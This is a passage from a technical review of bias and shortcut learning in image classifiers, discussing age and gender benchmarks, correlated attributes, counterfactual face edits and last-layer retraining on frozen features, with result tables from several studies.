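The age brackets are the most likely reason the scores change. Splitting UTKFace into equal halves puts the boundary at the median age, so people a year apart can have opposite labels. Hong and Yang's brackets avoid this. The race labels changed in a similar way, and two distinct categories are easier to tell apart than White people and everybody else. The SelecMix experiment also differed in using a pretrained network and keeping about 9% of the training images bias-conflicting.

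Results on BFFHQ give some support to the idea that the age brackets matter. BFFHQ also has age as the target, but its two classes are ages 10 to 29 and 40 to 59. In the same paper, Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary training classifies 56.2% of BFFHQ's conflicting faces correctly. On UTKFace, with the same roles, conflicting accuracy must be at least 84%. The BFFHQ training set is also much more skewed, with only 0.5% conflicting images, which alone could explain much of the drop. A cleaner test would move only the age boundary and keep the group sizes fixed.

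Whether age is easier to learn than gender therefore depends on which ages go into the two brackets. This is also a problem for methods that find bias-conflicting images by assuming that networks learn the bias attribute first. Hwang and colleagues, whose method makes that assumption, concede that it may be false and that in the worst case their method could increase reliance on the bias. On UTKFace, the method gained 2.9 points with age as the bias attribute and 0.1 with gender as the bias attribute. The smaller gain is what one might expect if there was little bias to correct.

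### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties that get mixed up here, *predictivity* and *availability*. Predictivity is how often a feature, used alone, gives the right label in the training data. Availability covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity justifies. In their artificial data, they made the shortcut more available by enlarging its signal or by passing the other feature through more layers of nonlinear transformation.

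Their score for reliance on the shortcut can be written as

reliance = (|Σ d·s| − |Σ d·c|) / n

At each of the n test points, d is the network's decision, s is the answer the shortcut indicates and c is the answer the core feature indicates, all coded as +1 or −1. A score of 1 means the network follows only the shortcut, and a score of −1 means it follows only the core feature. If a network agrees with the shortcut at 80% of the points and with the core feature at 60%, the two terms are 0.6 and 0.2, so its reliance is 0.4. If the ideal classifier for the same data scores 0.1, the network's shortcut bias is 0.3.

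Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using some simplifying approximations. As in their experiments, the preference for the more available feature appears only in nonlinear networks. With ReLU, a common nonlinearity, the network is biased towards the feature with the larger product of signal size and class separation. Class separation determines how predictive a feature is.

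In these terms, the contrast between a child and an adult is highly available, which raises the score when age is the target and lowers it when age is the bias attribute. But the lower gender score doesn't by itself show a shortcut bias, because an ideal classifier can have a large gap too. To show one, researchers would have to subtract the ideal classifier's reliance in each direction, and nobody has done that for the UTKFace swap.

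The closest attempt on faces is a CelebA test by Hermann and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 to predict the "attractive" label with smiling as the bias attribute. As they strengthened the correlation between the two attributes, accuracy rose on bias-aligned faces and fell on bias-conflicting ones, much more steeply than for their ideal classifier. They conclude that smiling is more available than attractiveness.

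The ideal classifier presumably used the attribute labels rather than the pixels. Smiling is fairly easy to see and attractiveness is a matter of taste, so even a good classifier that has only the photograph should rely on the smile more than one that is given the labels. Some of the apparent excess reliance on smiles may therefore come from the difficulty of predicting attractiveness. The reported results also don't include the reverse task, predicting smiles with attractiveness as the bias attribute, which would have been a good check.

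### Tests on pretrained networks

More recently, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) try to measure availability on real images in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. The kernel splits what a network can learn into separate patterns, and training fits the patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. They call an attribute available if it lines up with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. Across their datasets, which include CelebA's blond-hair task, the shortcut was less predictive than the target but more available.

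In the linear model, the eigenvalues depend on the images and not on the labels. So with the same photographs, a network that learns an attribute quickly as a target also learns it quickly as a bias attribute, which fits the asymmetry in the swap. But the eigenvalues also depend on how many images of each kind the training set contains, so availability in this sense is partly a product of the training correlation and not a fixed property of age or gender.

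Pretraining can change which attribute a network prefers. In a task where 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light, Lim and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 without pretraining relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the species. ImageNet pretraining suits this task because it teaches networks to recognise many breeds of dog. There is much less reason to expect it to help as much with the gender of small children.

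Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied predictivity on frozen networks, among them DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. They laid a texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object and trained a new classifier on the frozen features to name the object. "Texture followed" is the share of conflicting images for which the classifier named the class that went with the texture:

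| Training images whose texture matches the object | Conflicting accuracy | Texture followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 75% | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 11.4 | 85.5 |

These are averages over seven kinds of features, one of them raw pixels. The order held when Park and colleagues made the texture fainter or stronger. Most of the damage comes between 75% and 100%, as the last conflicting images disappear from training. The preferences that Scimeca and colleagues found at 100% may therefore not carry over to face benchmarks that keep some conflicting images.

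Neither of the 2026 studies swaps the target and the bias attribute. Park and colleagues never have the classifier predict the texture with the object as the shortcut, and their texture is a removable artificial layer. Age and gender show in the same facial features, so even a strong pretrained network may not separate them as easily as object and texture.

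## What do the splits miss when other attributes vary with age and gender?

Splitting a test set into aligned and conflicting faces using a labeled bias attribute also separates the photographs by anything else that varies with that attribute. In CelebA, for example, women wear makeup far more often than men. In UTKFace, the baby photographs probably come mostly from web searches, so photographs of adults and children may also differ in camera, lighting and pose. A network that responds to the look of a family snapshot could therefore have an alignment gap for age without using facial features.

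Suppose a smile classifier predicts "smiling" for everyone in heavy makeup and "not smiling" for everyone else. In Hong and Yang's makeup task, about two thirds of the women wear heavy makeup and almost none of the men do. If makeup is unrelated to smiling among people of the same gender, the classifier's gap for gender is about 66 points with equal group weights. The classifier would give a man and a woman in the same makeup the same prediction, but the gap looks like strong evidence that it uses gender. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the test set doesn't help, because the women still wear heavy makeup more often.

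The distinction affects how to fix the classifier. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the usual comparison by skin colour suggests adding photographs of dark-skinned women to the training set, whereas their own experiment suggested adding photographs of long-haired men and short-haired women of every race.

BFFHQ has correlates of this kind too. *BiasEdit* used a vision-language model to list keywords for each training image, then ranked the keywords by how much they reveal about the class. After "woman", the top words for the young class were "hair" and "dress". After "man", the top words for the old class were "suit" and "tie". A network that looks for neckties would get many old men right and most old women wrong, and its low conflicting accuracy would look just like reliance on facial signs of gender. (The word list describes the photographs, so it doesn't show that any network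 really uses the ties.)

### Changing the background and the objects

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2025) measures how much such correlates can change a published bias score. Its four photo datasets show people in whole scenes, not cropped faces, so the numbers don't carry over to UTKFace or CelebA. It also tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images or match images to text, instead of ordinary classifiers.

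They first checked how well other features predict gender in these collections. They reduced each photograph to one kind of information and trained a gender classifier on the result, with equal numbers of women and men:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy across the four collections |
|---|---|
| A list of the objects in the scene | 70.6–81.3% |
| The background, with the person blacked out | 58.3–66.3% |
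| The colours, with the image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels | 56.3–68.0% |
| The lighting alone | 49.9–60.1% |

The blacked-out area may still show the person's size and position, so some of the accuracy in the second row may not come from the background.

Hirota and colleagues then altered one feature at a time and recalculated the bias score. For models that answer questions, this score is the difference between men and women in how often the model says "yes" to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of about 20% of its original value. Slightly blurring the background changed the same model's score by 166% on one collection, but an older LLaVA model's score by only 6%. Changes in brightness moved the scores by less than 10% in all but one case. Removing objects from the photographs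 moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

The largest percentages make the changes sound bigger than they are. Hirota and colleagues left out scores below 0.005, but for a score just above that, a shift of less than one percentage point in the "yes" answers is a change of 166%. The theory behind the test also assumes that an alteration preserves the feature's overall distribution, which blurring every background clearly doesn't do, so some of the shift may occur because the images look odd. However, the lighting results show that not every alteration changes the scores.

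Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing a bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes, because they don't think anyone can build a benchmark free of correlates. The first half of their experiment would be easy to repeat on the face benchmarks by covering the face and checking whether a classifier can still predict the age bracket from the hair, collar and background.

### Two bias attributes at once

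A split on one attribute can hide the effect of a second, even when the second is labeled. In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) trained smile classifiers on CelebA photographs in which smiling was correlated with being both female and young. Errors were rarest for young women, more common when either gender or age conflicted with this pattern, and most common for old men, who conflict on both.

The smile classifier from *BiasEdit* mentioned earlier comes from a similar test, in which the people who aren't smiling are mostly male and older. Here it is next to three methods meant to reduce bias:

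| Method | Accuracy on images distributed like the training set | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.6 | 46.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| SelecMix | 79.8 | 50.4 |
| BiasEdit | 96.5 | 63.4 |

BiasEdit adds altered copies of the training photographs, made by giving an image editor instructions such as "Turn this woman into an old woman." It is the only method in the table that does much better than guessing in the worst group, though its 63.4% accuracy there is still poor for recognising a smile. Its accuracy on the usual kind of image barely drops.

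The model of an ideal classifier from earlier shows why two conflicts do so much more damage than one. Suppose that gender and age each agree with the target in 90% of the training images, independently of each other within each class, and that the target is moderately easy to see (m = 1). Each attribute then multiplies or divides the odds by nine. The last column shows what happens if the classifier stops using age and changes nothing else:

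| Test faces | Uses gender and age | Uses gender only |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned on both | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Conflicting on age only | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| Conflicting on gender only | 84.1 | 46.1 |
| Conflicting on both | 11.6 | 46.1 |

When only one attribute conflicts, the two cues cancel out and accuracy is 84.1%, the same as for a classifier that used neither. This classifier would therefore look much better than it is on a test set whose conflicting faces all conflicted on just one attribute. Splitting by gender and ignoring age gives 92% accuracy on aligned faces and 48% on conflicting ones, which hides the 11.6% accuracy on faces where both attributes conflict.

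Removing age raises accuracy for the worst group but lowers it from 84.1% to 46.1% for faces that conflict only on gender. The gender gap grows from 44 to 52 points, but this doesn't mean the classifier relies more on gender, because the weight on gender is the same in both columns. The gap grows because age had been preventing some of the errors that gender causes.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves, for a simplified linear model, that as training removes more shortcuts, accuracy in the worst group never falls, but accuracy in other groups can. The paper also tests this on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted. Removing its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background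 conflicted. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second.

### UrbanCars

Researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole effect. UrbanCars, the source of the urban and country cars mentioned earlier, was designed to expose it. Each image combines a car, a background and another object, each of which can be urban or country. According to *ExMap* (2024), there are 8,000 images, half for each type of car. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the object matches the car's type 95% of the time, independently of the background. If the background also matches 95% of the time, only about 20 of the 8,000 images have both a background and an object that conflict with the car.

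In Alavi's experiments, ordinary training reached 20.0% accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to images a first network got wrong, raised this to 71.2% and closed the gap for the background. But the drop in accuracy when only the object conflicted grew to 16.4 points. This matches the linear model's prediction that one measure can improve while another worsens. When Alavi trained on images with both shortcuts swapped out, worst-group accuracy reached 94.1%.

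Mertia and colleagues found a more serious failure with linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features. They tried PRISM, which uses text descriptions of the bias attributes to project them out of the features. A language model normally guesses what those attributes are, but Mertia and colleagues also supplied the right answers:

| Classifier | Overall | Worst group, split by background | Worst group, split by object | Worst group, split by both |
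|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.2 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| PRISM, guessed attributes | 61.5 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, correct attributes | 67.9 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 17.7 |

The first row shows that labelling only one attribute can overstate worst-group accuracy. Anyone who had labelled only the backgrounds would have reported 68.6% instead of 38.7%.

Mertia and colleagues describe PRISM's failure as another case of Whac-A-Mole. They found that the text directions for the two shortcuts overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, and suggest that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. That may partly explain the failure, but accuracy fell on both single-attribute splits and overall, so PRISM probably also removed information about the cars, a possibility Mertia and colleagues raise.

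### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

UrbanCars images are composites, so researchers can swap the background without changing any pixel of the car or the object. *Inference Dynamics* uses pairs of images that differ only in the background. If the classifier's answer changes within a pair, the background must be the cause. Face photographs aren't composites, so researchers have to edit a photograph or generate new faces, and then check what else has changed.

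*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* describes how to make such pairs from CelebA:

1. The researchers chose 720 test photographs, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and men.
2. They gave an image editor, InstructPix2Pix, written instructions to change the person's apparent sex.
3. Five people judged each pair, looking at features such as facial hair, jawline and brow. A pair stayed in if at least three of them accepted it, which left 230.
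4. Five other people checked the remaining pairs. They found that the edit had changed the person's apparent sex in 96.5% of them, and that hair colour and smile had survived about 96% of the time.

An ordinarily trained blond-hair classifier changed its answer on 10.3% of the pairs, but its equalized odds difference on the original test photographs was 47.1 points. This measure is the larger of the two differences between the sexes, not their average. Training the classifier to give both images in a pair the same answer reduced the changes to 2.5% of pairs, but the equalized odds difference rose to 51.0 points.

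The researchers' explanation is hair length, which correlates with sex in the photographs. A beard doesn't cause short hair, so editing a person's sex should leave hair length unchanged. A classifier that uses long hair as a sign of blondness would therefore pass the paired test and still treat men and women very differently. This is plausible, though the two figures come from different images, and blond men may be harder to recognise for other reasons. The filtering also discarded two thirds of the pairs, perhaps including the people whose sex was hardest to edit.

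The 10.3% is also hard to interpret because almost any edit will flip a few predictions. Alavi's method tests whether an edit changes a model's output more than a harmless edit does. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, when the harmless edits were small pixel changes, but flagged none when placebos were the comparison. A test of gender on faces should therefore include edits that redraw the face without changing the gender, and count how many predictions those flip.

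An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the attribute either. Alavi trained networks on images with eight shortcuts, any of which could predict the label. Changing one shortcut rarely flipped the answer because the other seven still predicted the original label, and a test that counted flips detected no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the network's output score revealed all eight. If an edit changes a man's jaw and brow but leaves his short hair and tie, a classifier that uses all four may well give the same answer with less confidence.

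### A benchmark of generated faces

The alternative to editing photographs is to generate every face. A generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and researchers look for directions in the space of those numbers that change one attribute. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, built a large benchmark this way. It tests face recognition, which means deciding whether two images show the same person, so it has no training correlation and no conflicting faces in the sense used so far. But it shows the method well:

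1. They generated 1,000 random faces, and a person selected 300 that looked real and changed race and gender as intended. A program then picked 100 of these that differed from each other.
2. They turned each face into six versions, a man and a woman who looked White, Black or East Asian. The aim was to keep everything else about the same.
3. They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, for a total of 10,200 images.
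4. They formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender.
5. Nine people judged each pair. Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and used the average of the other five to decide whether the pair counted as one person.

The last step is necessary because the people in the images don't exist, so there are no true identities to check against. Three public recognition models all made the fewest errors on White faces, but the results for gender were less consistent.

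Liang and colleagues found no statistical differences between the groups in how similar people thought the pairs were. This counts against the possibility that the generator produces less varied Black or East Asian faces, which would make different people look alike. They also saw similar trends when they repeated the test with the hair removed. Faces made from the same starting point have nearly identical hairstyles, which could otherwise give away the answer.

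Step 2 has a less obvious weakness. To find the directions for race and gender, Liang and colleagues labelled 100,000 generated faces with an existing classifier. If that classifier associates long hair with being female, making a face more female along the "gender" direction will also lengthen its hair. Balakrishnan, one of those colleagues, had used human labels in the 2020 study of gender classifiers because a classifier's biases would affect the edits. In the later study, people rated the finished faces, and their ratings agreed with the intended changes, but this doesn't rule out other changes they weren't asked about.

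### How the generator's correlations get in

In the 2020 study, human labels didn't always stop a change to one attribute from changing others. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Balakrishnan and colleagues fixed this by adjusting each direction so that moving along it left their estimates of the other labelled attributes unchanged. Even then, lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which they think is a likely reason why hair length seemed to have almost no effect on errors for men. They had labels for facial hair, so they could at least adjust for it statistically. They only noticed later that turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, for which they had no labels.

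The CelebA edits have a similar problem with makeup. InstructPix2Pix tended to remove makeup when making women look like men, and the researchers told the judges not to reject a pair for that reason alone. The pairs are therefore a poor test of whether a smile classifier uses gender or makeup.

Newer image editors are better, and researchers have begun to use them on photographs of people in context. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photographs of people at work and used a Gemini image model to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, with the same background, clothes and pose. When they checked the 480 images, 97.9% showed the intended race and gender, and other editors gave similar patterns on one of their tasks. They asked vision-language models which of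 two versions showed someone who earned more or seemed safer to approach. The models tended to pick the men for income and the women for safety, so the direction of the gender bias depended on the question.

An image editor may also distort some faces more than others. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most of the editors it tested preserved identity less well for old faces in CelebSET, but found no clear age trend in CelebA. If a classifier's prediction changes more often for old people after such edits, the editor could be the cause.

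Generating faces from a written prompt gives even less control. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces generated from neutral prompts with the world's population. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the difference was 0.40 to 0.67 for age and 0.23 to 0.81 for race. The study also looks at how asking for an emotion changes who appears. Anyone testing a smile classifier on generated faces would have to make sure the smiling people aren't also younger than the others.

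Testing a gender classifier on the men-and-girls case would require editing the age of a face, which none of these studies does. Deciding what the edit should preserve would also be hard. The jaw classifier described earlier might change its prediction for a boy if the edit aged his whole face, including the jaw, but not if it added only wrinkles and grey hair.

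## What do new linear heads on frozen features reveal?

Researchers can also replace part of a classifier's network, without editing the photographs, to find out whether a poor score comes from the backbone or from the head.

The gender classifier's head multiplies each number in the representation (z₁, z₂ and so on) by a weight, adds an intercept b, and answers "male" if the total is positive:

total = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

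Every score discussed so far depends only on the sign of this total, and so on both the features and the weights. If the classifier gets most women wrong, the features may contain too little information about gender, or they may contain plenty but the weights give age too much influence. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases.

To separate the two, researchers freeze the backbone, throw away the head and fit new ones. There are three main tests:

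- A *balanced head* predicts the target and learns from equal numbers of images in each group. Its accuracy shows how well a linear rule can recognise gender from these features when age is no help.
- A *biased head* also predicts the target, but learns from data with the original training correlation. Its accuracy shows what happens if somebody reuses the backbone without correcting the data.
- A *probe* predicts the bias attribute, here age.

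The earlier model of an ideal classifier shows how the tests can disagree. Imagine one backbone that outputs two numbers, the evidence about gender (with m = 1) and the person's age bracket. A second outputs only the evidence about gender, and a third only the age bracket. Each gets a biased head from training data that are 90% bias-aligned, and all the scores come from a balanced test set:

| The features contain | Balanced head | Biased head, aligned faces | Biased head, conflicting faces | Age probe |
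|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender evidence and age | 84.1 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 100 |
| Gender evidence only | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 50 |
| Age only | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The first two backbones score the same with a balanced head, but a biased head has a 52-point gap on one and none on the other. The first and third have the same probe score, although the third is useless for recognising gender.

### Last-layer retraining

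The balanced head started out as a repair for biased classifiers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method called deep feature reweighting, or DFR:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the backbone and discard the head.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep every image in the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others.
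4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these images, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different selections, and average the weights.

On CelebA's blond-hair task, a network with ordinary training was 46.9% accurate on the worst group. Replacing its head raised this to 88.3%, close to the 88.9% from training the whole network with GroupDRO. But average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

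The new head needs little data. CelebA's validation set contains only 182 blond men, according to the counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), so each of the ten selections has at most 728 photographs.

A more extreme experiment used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The network had to classify the clothing. When each digit always appeared with the same garment in training, the network got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet a new head trained on the same features with balanced data did well in every group. With photographs of cars and trucks in the bottom half, retraining the head worked only if some of the network's training images broke the pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem is how the head weights the features, not the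 features themselves.

The same group then used balanced heads to compare backbones. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), worst-group accuracy on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. With balanced heads, the ordinary backbone reached 91.1% and the GroupDRO backbone reached 90.0%. Across six datasets, including CelebA, no training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once every backbone had a balanced head. A new head also didn't improve the best GroupDRO networks on the same kind of data, which suggests that GroupDRO had mainly learned a better head.

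Some training choices move the two scores in opposite directions. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), CelebA networks had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their own heads, about five points below the best setting, but the highest with balanced heads.

A network can score well with a balanced head without having learned useful features from the skewed photographs. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted balanced heads to networks that had never trained on CelebA. A large network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.3% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.2% for the best network trained on CelebA, so pretraining had already supplied most of the features the head needed.

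Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy while leaving the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

An earlier study had found that a new head could help even when its data were as skewed as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the network's data and the head's data. A new head gave a clear improvement only when its data were better balanced than the network's, and it did worse when they were less balanced. Their measurements didn't support their initial hypothesis that ordinary training pulls each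 training image's features towards its class average, so that a head would learn better from unseen images.

The results of the first two tests therefore depend partly on the data used to train the head. Even "balanced" training can mean discarding images from the large groups, sampling images from the small groups more often, or giving the small groups more weight in the loss. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues got consistently better worst-group accuracy from discarding images than from the other two methods.

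### Six training methods with new heads

Deng and colleagues ran all three tests on CelebA's blond-hair task in their BiasFlow study. GroupDRO's collapse with a biased head, described earlier, is the most striking result, but they also tested five other training methods. One of them, DebiAN, trains a second network to discover unknown biases. All the backbones are ResNet-18 networks, and the figures are averages over three random seeds:

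| Training method | Own head, worst group | New biased head, worst group | New balanced head, worst group | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 40.0 | 83.3 | 93.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7 | 44.8 | 80.2 | 90.6 |
| DebiAN | 64.4 | 45.4 | 80.0 | 92.8 |
| DFR | 80.6 | 42.2 | 80.2 | 91.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 | 36.5 | 81.3 | 93.4 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 81.3 | 92.5 |

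The methods' scores span 42 points with their own heads, nine with new biased heads, and three with new balanced heads. Just Train Twice has the second-best score with its own head and the worst with a new biased one. Most of the difference between the methods' published scores therefore disappears when their heads are replaced, much as Izmailov and colleagues found.

The DFR row gives a rough idea of the noise. DFR's backbone also comes from ordinary training, but from a separate run, so the first and fourth rows show roughly how much results vary when the same training is repeated. They differ by two points with a biased head and three with a balanced one, so the order of the methods in those two columns probably means very little.

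GroupDRO also scores five points higher with its own head than with the new balanced one. Both heads are linear and use the same features, so a balanced head's score isn't the best that the features allow.

The gender probe is more than 90% accurate throughout, but training on the skewed hair-colour task may not be the reason. Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar probe and found that, for many of their networks, gender became harder to decode from the features during training on CelebA.

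Deng and colleagues then retrained all six with their penalty on the distance between the average features of men and women. This penalty requires gender labels for the training photographs.

| Training method, with the penalty | Own head, worst group | New biased head, worst group | New balanced head, worst group | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.6 | 44.6 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
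| Learning from Failure | 61.7 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 61.4 |
| DebiAN | 65.4 | 52.6 | 79.6 | 65.2 |
| DFR | 81.9 | 44.4 | 79.8 | 67.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 82.2 | 42.2 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GroupDRO | 88.0 | 64.1 | 84.4 | 72.2 |

The penalty makes gender harder to read in every backbone and raises every biased head's score. The gain is 23 points for GroupDRO and 15 for Learning from Failure, but about two for DFR, which is within the noise. Balanced heads score about the same as before, so the penalty does not seem to have removed much information about hair colour.

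Probe accuracy does not predict which backbones will resist a biased head. Gender is harder to predict from the DFR backbone than from the GroupDRO one (67.5% against 72.2%), yet the biased head does 20 points worse on the DFR backbone. About 58% of CelebA's training photographs show women, so a probe that always predicted "female" would score roughly 58%. The 61.4% for Learning from Failure is close to that baseline.

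### Why the biased head scores so much lower

On GroupDRO's original backbone, a new head trained on balanced data scores about 41 points higher than a new head trained on biased data. Gender may not explain the whole gap because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the two heads differ in more than the balance of their data.

The balanced heads are trained on validation photographs with the L-BFGS optimiser, while the biased heads are trained on the original training photographs with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch. The backbone was also trained on the biased heads' photographs, so its features may fit them unusually well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining a head on old training images worked significantly worse than retraining it on held-out ones.

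A cleaner comparison would fit both heads to validation photographs, with the same optimiser and the same number of images. This is awkward on CelebA because a balanced selection can have 728 photographs, 182 of them of blond men, but a skewed selection of that size would include only about seven. Hill and colleagues held the amount of data constant, and heads fitted to skewed data still did badly, so the difference in balance is probably the main cause here too.

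Even so, imbalance isn't only about gender. Blond hair is rare in CelebA, which gives any head trained on the original data a reason to answer "not blond". These are the odds in the training set:

| Photographs | Not blond | Blond | Odds against blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 48 to 1 |
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 3 to 1 |
| Everyone | 138,503 | 24,267 | 5.7 to 1 |

The ideal-classifier model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Let x now be the evidence about hair colour, with m = 1.3, and consider the accuracy on blond men:

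- If the head can read gender, it needs enough evidence to overcome odds of 48 to 1. That means x > log(48) / 2.6, or about 1.49, and 42% of blond men pass.
- If the features contain nothing about gender, the head has to overcome odds of only 5.7 to 1. The threshold falls to 0.67, and 74% pass.
- A balanced head has a threshold of zero, and 90% pass.

The model is only an illustration, because I chose m to bring the first figure close to the real one. In the model, gender accounts for 32 of the 48 points between the biased and balanced heads, and the rarity of blond hair accounts for the other 16. Removing all the information about gender would therefore not bring a biased head up to the level of a balanced one. The 64.1% for GroupDRO with the penalty may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

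How the head is fitted also affects which features it relies on. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the squared weights, which favors features with larger values because they need smaller weights. If a backbone multiplied its age feature by ten, a head could get the same effect from a tenth of the weight, with a hundredth of the penalty, so it would tend to rely more on age. Gradient descent has a similar effect even without a penalty, at least when a linear rule can separate the training classes perfectly.

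Holstege and colleagues remove this preference by "whitening" the features, which means rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. In whitened coordinates, the usual penalty on the original weights is

penalty = τ × (v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty, v₁ is the weight on the first whitened feature and λ₁ is the variance of that feature before whitening. A large variance makes a weight cheap. Fitting the head to whitened features replaces every λ with 1.

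Whitening frozen features before fitting a new linear head significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA's blond-hair task and on bird photographs, where the gain was 13.5 points. The heads fitted with and without whitening used the same features and the same skewed data. Whitening adds no information, since any linear rule on the whitened features can be rewritten as a linear rule on the original ones. The better head was therefore already possible with the original features, but the usual fitting procedure did not produce it.

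Whitening made no significant difference for balanced heads on CelebA, although it helped on the bird dataset. Whitening relies on the bias attribute having a large variance in the features. On a text task where the bias attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", it gave no reliable improvement.

### More training and a new task

People who reuse a network often go on training all of it and not just the head. Deng and colleagues tested this by taking each finished network and continuing with 30 epochs of ordinary training on the original skewed photographs. These are the worst-group accuracies before and after:

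| Training method | Before | After | With the penalty, before | With the penalty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 40.9 | 54.6 | 42.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 46.1 |
| DebiAN | 64.4 | 43.7 | 65.4 | 45.7 |
| DFR | 80.6 | 43.7 | 81.9 | 63.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 | 42.8 | 82.2 | 44.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 42.6 | 88.0 | 44.4 |

When the backbone can change along with the head, nearly all the networks end up between 41% and 47% accuracy. The GroupDRO network with the penalty had kept 64.1% with a frozen backbone, but it fell to 44.4% here, less than two points above the version without the penalty. The biased-head test is therefore a poor guide to what will happen if somebody fine-tunes the whole network.

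DFR with the penalty is the exception, and Deng and colleagues call it the clearest case of lasting improvement. But its 63.5% has a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs, so the results must have varied widely. The result is also odd because a new biased head on the same frozen backbone scored only 44.4%. One possible explanation is that continued training started from DFR's balanced head and, in some runs, the head hadn't changed much after 30 epochs.

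In another experiment they froze the blond-hair backbones and trained new heads to recognise smiles, using CelebA's standard training data. The penalty helped some backbones and hurt others. Their probes for other attributes suggest a reason, since one of them tested whether a linear classifier could tell that a person's mouth was open, which is presumably useful for recognising a smile. The table shows how many points the penalty added or removed:

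| Training method | Open-mouth probe | Smile head, overall | Smile head, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.7 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| GroupDRO | −0.3 | +2.0 | +5.6 |
| Just Train Twice | −4.7 | −0.7 | −3.3 |
| Learning from Failure | −5.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| DFR | −7.4 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| DebiAN | −13.2 | −4.5 | −3.4 |

The backbones that lost the most information about open mouths also lost the most accuracy on smiles. This is only suggestive, because there were just six backbones and results varied a lot between runs. Still, testing a balanced head on the original task may not reveal damage to the features. For example, the penalty only lowered the DebiAN backbone's balanced score for blond hair from 80.0% to 79.6%.

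### Five heads on the same CLIP features

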